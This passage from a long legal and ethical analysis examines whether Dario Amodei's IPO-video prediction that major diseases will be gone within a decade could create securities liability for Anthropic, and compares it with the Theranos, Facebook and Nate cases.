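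The SEC can change the exclusion by rule, but it hasn't done so. Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements* describes the May 2026 proposals in detail and mentions no such change. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins suggested a new safe harbor in February. It would protect public companies from suits for failing to report how highly publicized events affected their business, which is a different problem.

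An older SEC rule, Rule 175, protects some forecasts in documents filed with the agency, including registration statements, if the company made the forecasts in good faith and had a reasonable basis for them. But the rule mainly covers financial projections and management's plans. Anthropic also appears to have posted the video publicly instead of filing it, which would put the video outside the rule.

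### Bespeaks caution and the Trump casino bonds

Courts developed a protection for forecasts before Congress did. Under this rule, called "bespeaks caution", a prediction isn't misleading if it comes with specific warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the rule "an important line of defense" for companies that can't use other protections, and says private companies can use it too.

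The leading case is about $675 million of bonds that Donald Trump's companies sold in 1988 to finish building the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the partnership behind the project said it believed the casino would earn enough to pay all its debts. The casino opened in 1990 and soon ran into financial trouble, and bondholders sued.

In 1993 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of the case. The prospectus had warned that the casino had no operating history, faced strong competition in Atlantic City and might not earn enough to pay the bondholders. Nobody who read those warnings could reasonably have treated the partnership's belief as a guarantee. But the court also held that warnings must be "substantive and tailored" to the prediction, and that a general statement that investments are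 risky is not enough.

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of warnings, but an investor who reads that AI could threaten humanity hasn't been warned that it might fail to cure Alzheimer's by 2036. Anthropic needs a warning closer to the casino's, such as a statement that medical advances may take much longer than its leaders expect. If the prospectus includes such a warning, this defence becomes strong.

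Another difference is that the casino's prospectus contained both the prediction and the warnings, while Amodei made his prediction in a video and Anthropic put its warnings in the prospectus. This probably matters less than it seems, because under the SEC's 2005 rules, courts are supposed to judge a Section 12(a)(2) claim by the information the buyer had received by the time of the sale. People who ordered shares in the IPO should have received the prospectus or a link to it.

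The same timing rule works against Anthropic on another point, because Amodei's more careful remarks of 19 November can't correct what he had told people who had already agreed to buy.

The casino ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, where an investor would be most likely to sue, but those courts apply similar rules.

### What Facebook told analysts during its roadshow

The bespeaks caution doctrine covers predictions, but it doesn't excuse a company that warns of a danger it knows has already arrived. Investors made this argument against Facebook after its IPO in May 2012.

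During its IPO roadshow, Facebook cut its internal revenue forecasts because users were moving to phones, where it showed them fewer ads. It told analysts at its underwriters about the cut, and they lowered their own forecasts and passed the news to some large investors. The public got an amended prospectus, which said that growing mobile use might hurt revenue. Facebook sold its shares at $38, and within four months they fell below $18.

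Facebook argued that it had no duty to publish internal forecasts and that it had warned about mobile use. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that a warning that something "may" happen could mislead investors if it was already happening. Facebook settled before trial in 2018 for $35 million, about 0.2% of the $16 billion offering.

An investor suing Anthropic would need to show a similar difference between what the company knew and what it told the public. An internal forecast that put cures in the 2040s, or a private call in which executives told bank analysts to ignore the disease prediction, would be very damaging. Nobody has reported either. Without such evidence, the investor has only a bold forecast and a more cautious prospectus, both of which were public.

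### Whether the sentence is too vague to count

Companies often say that they are excellent and that their future is bright, and courts call such talk puffery. In *Raab v. General Physics* (1993), an appeals court threw out a claim over a company's statement that it was poised to carry its growth and success well into the future, because the court found that no reasonable investor would have bought shares on the basis of that statement.

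"Relics of the past" sounds like puffery too. It is a figure of speech, and Amodei gave no number of patients or deaths that would show whether he was right.

But Amodei named four groups of diseases and gave a deadline, which makes his prediction much more specific than ordinary optimism. If cancer is still killing millions of people in November 2036, he will clearly have been wrong, even though "relic" is imprecise. A court could still find the prediction too grand for an investor to rely on, but it would have to explain why a chief executive's date for a named event was mere sales talk.

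In the August post that 박 quoted, Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. This could help Anthropic, because a lawyer could argue that reasonable investors ignore clichés. The argument would embarrass Anthropic, though, because it implies that investors should have known not to believe its chief executive.

The deadline therefore probably gets the sentence past the puffery defence, though not by a wide margin.

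### What "I think" protects

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court set the rules for when a statement of opinion can lead to liability. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued under Section 11. Lower courts have since used the same approach for the other two laws.

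Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability in the following situations.

| Problem | Example from the ruling | Amodei's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | A chief executive says she believes her company obeys the law when she thinks it doesn't | He has made similar forecasts since 2024 |
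| It contains a false fact | A company says its TVs have the best picture because of a patented technology that it doesn't have | It gives no supporting fact |
| It leaves out something important about its basis | A company says it believes it obeys the law but has never asked a lawyer | He didn't mention the conditions he had attached in his essay |

Amodei is well protected on the first point. He had published his reasoning two years earlier, and Mion reported a similar forecast in September, before Anthropic's public filing. An investor could argue that the September version was softer, and would want to see every draft of the video script to learn who strengthened the forecast. But people often state the same belief more firmly at some times than others.

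The phrase "I think" makes it easier to argue that the sentence is an opinion, but a court would probably treat the whole sentence as a prediction even without it, because nobody can know in 2026 whether Alzheimer's will exist in 2036. An investor would therefore gain little by arguing that "I think" applies only to the date in Reece's transcript.

Saying "I think" doesn't help Amodei on the third point. Kagan noted that investors don't expect opinions in a registration statement to be "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments". They assume the speaker has looked into the matter, and they can be misled if he leaves out facts that conflict with that assumption. A roadshow video is less formal than a registration statement, but Anthropic made this one to sell shares and could edit it.

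### The buyer's best argument

The strongest argument in a suit would be that the video omitted the basis for the prediction. The reported parts of the video include neither the condition about powerful AI nor the separate goals for each disease that EconoTimes found in Amodei's essay.

Investors might also have assumed that the prediction rested on findings from Anthropic's own laboratories, when its most advanced therapy had been tested only in mice. A buyer could argue that these facts would have changed how he understood "less than a decade", and that Amodei obviously knew them. If he did, Anthropic would struggle to prove under Section 12(a)(2) that it couldn't have known what it had left out.

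Anthropic would answer that none of this was secret. The essay was online, and the company had published the details of its drug work two weeks before the video. *Omnicare* also doesn't require a speaker to list every fact that weighs against an opinion. An investor has to identify particular missing facts that make the opinion misleading when read fairly and in context, which Kagan warned would be "no small task".

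*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) shows how hard it can be to hold a company liable for a prediction. Sanofi executives had said they were confident that US regulators would approve a multiple sclerosis drug, but didn't disclose that the regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. The regulators rejected the drug in 2013, and holders of securities that depended on its approval lost most of their money. A federal appeals court in New York still ruled for Sanofi. It found that the executives' optimism didn't conflict with what they knew, and that sophisticated investors should have expected regulators to raise objections.

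Sanofi had not told investors about specific criticism it received from the regulator that would decide the matter. Anthropic is not known to have withheld anything comparable. But the Sanofi investors were sophisticated buyers of an unusual security, while Anthropic made its video public, and ordinary investors may know very little about how long drug trials take.

### Whether it mattered to someone buying an AI company

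A misleading statement leads to liability only if it is "material". Under the Supreme Court's test, a statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important in light of all the available information. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company.

This test gives Anthropic its best argument. Amodei didn't say that Anthropic would cure the diseases or earn anything from the cures, and medicine probably brings in a few percent of the company's revenue at most. The prospectus gave investors figures on sales, losses and computing costs, and it seems unlikely that a fund manager would pay $83 instead of $80 because of a few seconds of video about Alzheimer's.

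The doctors' replies strengthen the argument. Constantin had reported their objections by 12 November, six days before Anthropic set the IPO price. Investors who followed the news knew that experts considered the timeline impossible, and demand was still high enough for the company to sell more shares than planned at a price above its range.

In 1983 Steve Jobs predicted that Apple's new Lisa computer would be phenomenally successful in its first year, but it sold badly and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 1989 that the optimism about the Lisa hadn't misled the market, because at least twenty press articles had described the risks. The shareholders did get a trial over Apple's praise for a new disk drive, because internal tests had found problems that the press didn't know about.

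That reasoning works best under Rule 10b-5, where investors usually argue that a false statement distorted the market price. Under Section 12(a)(2), a court would focus more on what the particular buyer knew. A buyer who watched the video on Anthropic's website and never saw the doctors' posts could fairly say the news coverage didn't help him.

The buyer could also reply that the sentence mattered as a sign of how powerful AI was about to become, since most of Anthropic's valuation depends on that. The company chose to include the sentence in a 42-minute video, which suggests that somebody there thought it would help sell shares. These are decent arguments, but the more the sentence is treated as a general statement about the power of AI, the vaguer it becomes and the easier it is to call puffery.

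A suit based on this sentence alone would therefore probably fail, most likely because a court would see the sentence as a sincere opinion or find that it added too little to the information investors already had. The sentence would be more useful to plaintiffs in a larger case, as one of several examples of Anthropic promising more than it could support.

### What a buyer could recover

Even a buyer who won on all these points would need to have lost money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17, according to Faridi. They then fell for several days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that they were below the offer price before the market opened on the 24th. They fell as low as $75.61 that day.

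The lowest price that week was $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares then recovered fast. AiSeek gives a 15.9% rise for Monday 30 November, which implies that they closed at about $92 on the Friday before. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that by 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, which is about $120.

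The table shows outcomes for someone who bought 100 shares in the IPO for $8,300 and sold them at different times. The last column gives the most they could recover under Section 12(a)(2), excluding interest.

| Sold on | Price per share | Gain or loss | Most the buyer could recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 November, at the day's low | $75.61 | $739 loss | $739 |
| 24 November, at the close | $81.91 | $109 loss | $109 |
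| 30 November, at the close | $106.45 | $2,345 gain | Nothing |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $3,700 gain | Nothing |

Section 12(a)(2) gives a buyer who still owns the shares a different remedy, which is to return them for what he paid, plus interest. This is worthless now, because nobody would exchange shares worth $120 for $83. It would become valuable if the price fell well below $83 and stayed there.

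People who bought at the higher first-day prices would recover little under Section 11, even if the prospectus itself contained a false statement. Section 11 covers only losses below the offer price, so someone who buys at $97.17 and sells at $81.91 loses $15.26 a share but can recover at most $1.09 of it. Recovering the rest would require proving fraud.

The seller who lost $739 might also get less than that, or nothing. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for any part of the fall that it could show had another cause, and it would have a good case for saying that some of it did. Faridi described a wider drop in technology shares at the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a sell-off in AI shares that had spread from Asia to the United States by 20 November. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the reason for the fall on the 24th wasn't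 immediately clear. Nobody seems to have connected the fall with cancer or Alzheimer's.

19 November was the day the market could have reacted to the prediction. Amodei conceded that day that there were only early results in medicine so far, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price.

### Why nobody can wait until 2036

The deadlines for filing a suit don't allow an investor to wait and see whether the diseases disappear. A claim under Section 12(a)(2) must be filed within one year after the buyer discovered, or should have discovered, the misleading statement, and no more than three years after the sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Time limitations on the commencement of civil actions*, fraud claims must be filed within two years after discovery or five years after the violation, whichever comes first.

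The three-year and five-year limits are periods of repose, which means they run out even if the investor had no way of discovering the problem in time. The U.S. Department of Justice used that term for the five-year limit in a brief to the Supreme Court.

The next table compares these dates with the progress of a drug that AI discovered on the day of the video and that went through trials twice as fast as usual.

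| Date | What happens | Where the drug would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2027 | Section 12(a)(2) claims end for buyers who should have known at once | Finishing safety tests before human trials |
| November 2029 | All Section 12(a)(2) claims end | In phase 2 |
| November 2031 | All private fraud claims end | In phase 3 |
| February 2033 | | Approved |
| November 2036 | Amodei's deadline | In use for less than four years |

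The first date is a danger for investors. Doctors objected to the prediction within hours, so Anthropic could argue that any careful buyer should have discovered the problem by the time of the sale. That would leave only one year to sue.

All private claims will therefore expire at least five years before anyone can say for certain whether Amodei was right. Courts judge a prediction by what the speaker believed and knew when he made it, so this is less unfair than it sounds. Proving that cancer was still uncured in 2036 would be neither necessary nor sufficient for an investor to win. The relevant evidence, such as script drafts and internal forecasts, already exists.

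The SEC has more time, generally five years to seek fines and ten years to seek an injunction or, in cases of intentional fraud, to recover illegal profits. Ten years from the closing of the sale is 20 November 2036, ten days after Amodei's prediction expires.

### Suits and inquiries so far

As of early December, there is no publicly known investor lawsuit against Anthropic or SEC inquiry over the sentence. The SEC normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that none exists. The agency can act even if no investor lost money, and for some violations in the sale of shares it has to prove only carelessness.

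The SEC's record on exaggerated claims about AI suggests that it would have little interest in this prediction. In March 2024 it announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for saying that they used AI in ways they didn't. Investigators could check those claims because they described what the firms were already doing. It would be much harder to bring a case over a forecast about 2036.

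Private lawyers have little reason to sue while the shares trade at around $120, because almost everyone who bought in the IPO and kept the shares has made money. But if the price dropped to half the offer price before November 2029, buyers who had held all 1.127 billion shares since the IPO would be down about $47 billion. Lawyers would go through the whole video looking for statements to sue over, and they would easily find the disease prediction.

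## Judging the criticism of making the prediction while raising money

Most of the experts who rejected the prediction did not mention that Amodei was selling shares, and they would presumably have rejected the same deadline in a lecture. Dave Ricks was already sceptical in March, when he called AI "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry problems (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*).

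A smaller group objected to the sales setting or questioned Amodei's honesty, and medical evidence alone can't settle those complaints. Whether the deadline turns out to be right won't show whether he should have told investors what he believed, or whether he was too confident in front of people whose money he wanted.

| Critic | Main objection | Mentions the share sale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Topol, cardiologist | The goal is unattainable in ten years | No |
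| Dave Ricks, drug company chief | Biology is mostly unmapped and trials are slow | No |
| Karl Lauterbach, physician and former minister | The timeline is impossible, and Amodei may be misleading the public | Not in the reported parts |
| Geoff Shullenberger, writer | There are parallels with Elizabeth Holmes | No |
| Charlotte Alter, journalist | It's unclear how the claim differs from Holmes's | No |
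| Gary Marcus, AI critic | The timeline is fantasy and the claims resemble Holmes's | Yes |
| Rami Elghandour, biotech executive | The remark reeks "of desperation" | Yes |

### Amodei's interest in being believed

Amodei stood to gain if investors believed him. Each extra dollar on the offer price brought Anthropic about $1.1 billion, counting the additional shares the banks bought. It also brought each founder about $3.4 million from share sales, assuming they sold equal amounts.

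The shares the founders kept matter much more. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, puts their average wealth at $26.7 billion at the opening price of $111.50. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, the average founder holds about 240 million shares and gains about $240 million for every dollar the price rises.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which partly answers the charge of greed. Amodei would still keep $48 million of every $240 million, if his stake is average. He would also still have a reason to want a high share price, because a donor who expects his gifts to do good wants them to be large.

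Some evidence links a chief executive's manner in a roadshow video to the offer price. In *Perceptions and Price* (2017), Blankespoor, Hendricks and Miller showed people 30-second clips from IPO roadshows with the sound altered to make the words unintelligible. Companies whose chief executives made a better impression had higher offer prices, even after the researchers allowed for the usual financial differences. The link was stronger for companies that used more uncertain language in their registration statements.

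That last result fits Anthropic uncomfortably well, because it had a cautious prospectus and a confident chief executive. But the study can't show that a sentence about cancer raises the price, because the viewers couldn't understand what anyone was saying. It may also be that better companies have more impressive chief executives.

Elghandour's word "desperation", which TechSpot quotes, is harder to defend, because Anthropic already held $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count and found plenty of buyers for its shares. It does, however, have enormous computing bills.

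Elghandour knows this kind of setting because he was running Arcellx, which was developing a cell therapy for blood cancer, when it went public in 2022. US rules forbid companies to promote an experimental drug as safe or effective before regulators approve it. A biotech chief who told investors that his unapproved drug would make a cancer a relic of the past could be in trouble with the FDA as well as the SEC. Amodei had no drug to promote, so he was freer to talk about ending cancer than someone with a cancer therapy in trials.

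### What his earlier forecasts prove

Amodei's defenders can point out that he held these views long before the IPO. He published his essay on the subject in October 2024. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that he became emotional about his father's death while discussing AI in August 2025. By March 2026, Angelo was crediting him with the phrase "compressed 21st century", his name for a hundred years of progress in ten.

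This is strong evidence that he means what he says. It is weaker evidence that money had nothing to do with the prediction, because Anthropic was also raising money in those years. Amazon announced another $4 billion investment six weeks after the essay came out, and Anthropic completed a $13 billion private round about a month after Lichtenberg's article. Because the company raises money so often, Amodei almost always has a financial interest when he speaks as its chief executive.

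Amodei has also said things that could put investors off while courting them. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already trying to attract buyers for its IPO when he admitted in August that AI companies hadn't delivered on their promises. Someone who cared only about the share price probably wouldn't have said that.

The strong demand for the shares is a weaker defense of Amodei. It shows that Anthropic could probably have sold its shares without the prediction, but the banks took orders after the video came out, so the prediction may still have affected demand.

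Amodei was more cautious both before and after the sales campaign than in the video, which is the most troubling fact for him. This could be chance, because people speak loosely on camera, but Anthropic chose to publish a version without the conditions that would have made the forecast less exciting. The conflict-of-interest criticism is therefore fair as a complaint about those omissions, but much weaker as a claim that Amodei made up a belief to sell shares.

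### False hope for patients

A patient who hears that cancer will be gone within ten years might put off an unpleasant treatment, spend savings on something unproven, or be badly disappointed. The best-known doctors who responded to Amodei didn't argue that the prediction could harm patients in these ways. Topol came closest when he wrote that he wished the prediction would come true.

Doctors and patient advocates have raised related worries about other promises. In *Alternative cancer clinics, distrust of medicine, and MAHA*, Gorski (2026) discusses a *New York Times* article about a man with terminal lung cancer who chased cures that didn't exist. In a 2018 study, Johnson and colleagues found that patients with curable cancers who chose alternative medicine alone had about two and a half times the risk of death of similar patients who had standard treatment.

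Eight days before the video, Zachary (2026) complained in *Come With Me If You Want To Live* that companies were rushing to build AI for cancer patients without asking whether patients wanted it. The newsletter is about products such as chatbots and symptom trackers, so it doesn't apply directly to a forecast. But Amodei's sentence has a similar problem, since he was telling fund managers about the future of people with cancer, who saw it as a clip on X.

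Emilia Javorsky, the physician who disputes AI companies' claims about cancer, lost a parent to the disease, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Her loss was similar to Amodei's, but she came to nearly the opposite view of what AI companies should promise.

In 1998, talk of a cancer cure affected both patients and share prices. *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about two drugs that had shrunk tumours in mice, and quoted the Nobel laureate James Watson as saying their discoverer would cure cancer in two years. Watson disputed the quotation. Patients flooded hospitals with calls asking for the drugs, which weren't available and never became the cure people had hoped for.

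Shares in EntreMed, the small company with rights to the drugs, closed at about $12 on the Friday before the story. They opened at $85 on the Monday and closed near $52. Huberman and Regev (2001), in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, pointed out that *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the science more than five months earlier.

Both effects should be weaker in Anthropic's case. Patients in 1998 could ask for a particular drug by name, and they thought it would be available soon. Amodei offered no treatment that anyone could request or buy, and ten years is too long for a dying person to wait. EntreMed's value also depended on those two drugs, while Anthropic makes most of its money from software.

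The danger is probably greater for people with slow illnesses. A 50-year-old with high cholesterol might care less about taking his daily pills if he expects heart disease to be cured before he turns 60. This harm is plausible, but nobody has shown that the video caused it. The writer Alheli Picazo raised a different worry in the post that Marcus reproduced. Each fantastical promise, she wrote, strengthens "the case against trusting them", meaning chief executives and their products. If she's right, the harm could come later, when patients ignore an AI tool that would have helped them.

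### What Elizabeth Holmes told investors

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003 and promised to run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Marcus wrote that Amodei's claims would have made her blush, and the virologist Angela Rasmussen answered the clip with a mock promise to test for every disease with one drop of blood. Shullenberger said only that there were "at least some parallels". Alter asked the most precise question, which was why only Holmes was a fraud if, as Alter thought, both she and Amodei said "can" when they meant that something might be possible one day.

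The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) counters her argument because it describes false statements about what Theranos had already done.

| What investors heard | What was happening |
| --- | --- |
| Theranos ran its tests only on its own devices | It ran just 12 kinds of test on its own Edison device and used other companies' machines for the rest |
| A device was testing a visitor's blood during a demonstration | The device was running an empty program, while staff secretly tested some samples on other machines |
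| The US Defense Department had brought in $200 million of revenue | Theranos had no revenue at all in 2012 or 2013 |
| Large drug companies had validated the technology | Holmes had put their logos on favourable reports herself |
| The partnership with the pharmacy chain Walgreens was growing | Walgreens was cutting back |

Holmes was describing tests, customers and revenue that investors believed already existed, rather than saying that the device might work one day. She was in a position to know the truth, and employees warned her that the Edison kept failing quality checks.

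The U.S. Department of Justice's *Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty Of Investor Fraud* reports that, after a 15-week trial, a jury convicted Holmes of one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, which is fraud carried out through electronic communications. The jury acquitted her on four charges about patients and couldn't agree on three others about investors. The judge sentenced her to 135 months in prison, a little over 11 years.

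The judge also ordered Holmes and Theranos's president, Sunny Balwani, to repay $452 million between them. A separate jury had convicted Balwani on every count. The appeals court upheld both convictions, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, as Faheid (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*.

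### How far the comparison works

Holmes testified that she believed the technology would succeed, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, but the jury still convicted her. Believing that a product will eventually work doesn't excuse lying about what it does now, so Amodei's sincerity would not protect him either if Anthropic had invented laboratory results. His sincerity matters here because his statement is only about the future.

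A forecast can still be part of a fraud, though. One Theranos investor received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. The company reported less than $2 million in total income to the tax authorities that year. The appeals court treated the projection as part of the deception because Holmes and Balwani knew how little money was coming in. To make a similar case against Amodei, critics would need evidence that he knew of something that ruled out his timeline. His knowing that biology is difficult and trials are slow isn't enough, since he had written about both in public.

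Critics could look for a closer parallel in what Anthropic says its technology has already done, such as Claude's laboratory results. Those claims are already either true or false, and outside scientists can try to repeat the work. So far there is no evidence that Anthropic faked anything.

The resemblance that Shullenberger and others noticed between Amodei and Holmes is mostly in their style of persuasion. Holmes used to talk about an uncle who died of cancer and a world where people wouldn't have to say goodbye too soon, and Amodei talks about his father and an age of miracles. Listeners who remember Theranos have good reason to ask for evidence when a founder talks this way. But Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, and its customers can see for themselves whether Claude works.

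The comparison is also partly habit. In April, seven months before the video, The Washington Times (2026) had already grouped Amodei with Holmes, Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork, in an article about leaks and arguments at Anthropic and the company's coming IPO.

Neumann is arguably the better match. When WeWork tried to go public in 2019, it told investors its mission was to "elevate the world's consciousness". Nobody convicted Neumann of fraud. Investors looked at the losses, which were about as large as the company's revenue, and WeWork had to withdraw the offering. Anthropic's finances were much stronger, so its investors had less reason to mind the grand language.

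### The case of the shopping app Nate

In April 2025, US prosecutors brought the same kind of case against Albert Saniger, the founder of an AI company, charging him with securities fraud and wire fraud. His app, Nate, was supposed to buy things from any online shop with one tap. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed the purchases without human help, except in unusual cases.

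According to the prosecutors, the true share of purchases that the AI completed was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were typing in the orders by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger hid this by restricting access to the figures and telling employees the figures were a trade secret. The SEC also sued him.

If the allegations are right, Saniger could have checked his claim on the day he made it by looking at his own company's data. If he had said only that AI would handle most online shopping within ten years, he would probably have faced no charges, even if the forecast was foolish. Amodei's prediction is much closer to that forecast than to what prosecutors say Saniger told investors.

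### How other AI leaders talk about cures

The newsletter Transformer describes talk of curing cancer as nearly universal in messages from AI chief executives. TechSpot mocked Amodei's prediction but conceded that he wasn't alone.

| Speaker | What he said about medicine | Deadline | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Four groups of diseases "will be" relics | Less than a decade | IPO video |
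| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI can be used to "cure all disease" | "Maybe within the next decade or so" | Television interview |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI may work out how to cure cancer | None | Blog post about computing power |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AI will make big advances in health, and might eventually make death a choice | 12 to 18 months for the advances | Public remarks a week before Amodei's video |

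The Argument's list of such statements includes a claim Hassabis made on *60 Minutes* in April 2025. It is broader than Amodei's, but his "maybe" is a clearer hedge than "I think". He has a financial interest too. Isomorphic Labs, which he also runs, announced a $600 million investment three weeks before the broadcast.

Hassabis hopes to make drug development much faster, but Isomorphic has moved more slowly than he expected. In January 2025 he said it would probably have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. A one-year delay is normal in drug development, but it would use up a tenth of the decade Amodei predicted.

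Altman wrote in September 2025 that "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", as Transformer reported. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The figure came from a deal announced the day before, in which Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company built at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. Altman was therefore also linking a cure for cancer to a plan that needed a great deal of outside investment, though he was much less definite than Amodei.

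Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the claim that people can check soonest. By about May 2028 it should be clear whether AI has brought major advances in treating disease, although what counts as "major" is very open to argument. He gave no date for making death a choice. He has also promoted the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help create a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer, according to The Argument. One dog is very weak evidence, but it is at least an example of something somebody did.

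OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars from private investors, so Brockman and Altman have much the same conflict of interest as Amodei. Because others in the industry use similar language, it is less likely that Anthropic invented it for its IPO, but that doesn't excuse it, since a whole industry can exaggerate. Amodei also made his prediction as part of a public share offering, where ordinary people could act on it by ordering shares.

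### The case for letting investors hear it

For decades the SEC kept forecasts out of company filings because it feared that investors would trust them too much. Critics, including the law professor Homer Kripke, argued in the 1970s that investors buy shares for what a company will do later, so the ban withheld what they most wanted to know. Large investors could often get the forecasts anyway by talking to managers. The SEC began to allow forecasts during that decade.

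Kripke's argument applies well to Amodei. If he tells fund managers in private that most disease will soon be gone, small investors are better off hearing it too. His beliefs also matter more than most chief executives' do, because the founders control the company and shareholders can't easily stop them from acting on those beliefs. Someone who expects cancer to end by 2036 may spend heavily on laboratories and computing power, so an investor who thinks he is wrong needs to know what he believes before buying shares.

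The video gave sceptics useful information. Marcus had already written that he wouldn't invest in the IPO, and he treated the prediction as another reason not to. d'Ancona thought the whole company was presenting "hubris" as morality, and readers can judge that claim more easily when the company's leaders speak freely.

Others objected to the share sale for reasons unrelated to medicine. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day trading began because they wanted a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic wanted to show it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Amodei's timeline probably depends on the kind of rapid progress the protesters want to stop, so investors who liked the prediction had reason to ask how he planned to fulfill it.

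This defence justifies telling investors about the forecast, but it also requires telling them what the forecast depends on, which would have added perhaps ten seconds to a 42-minute video.
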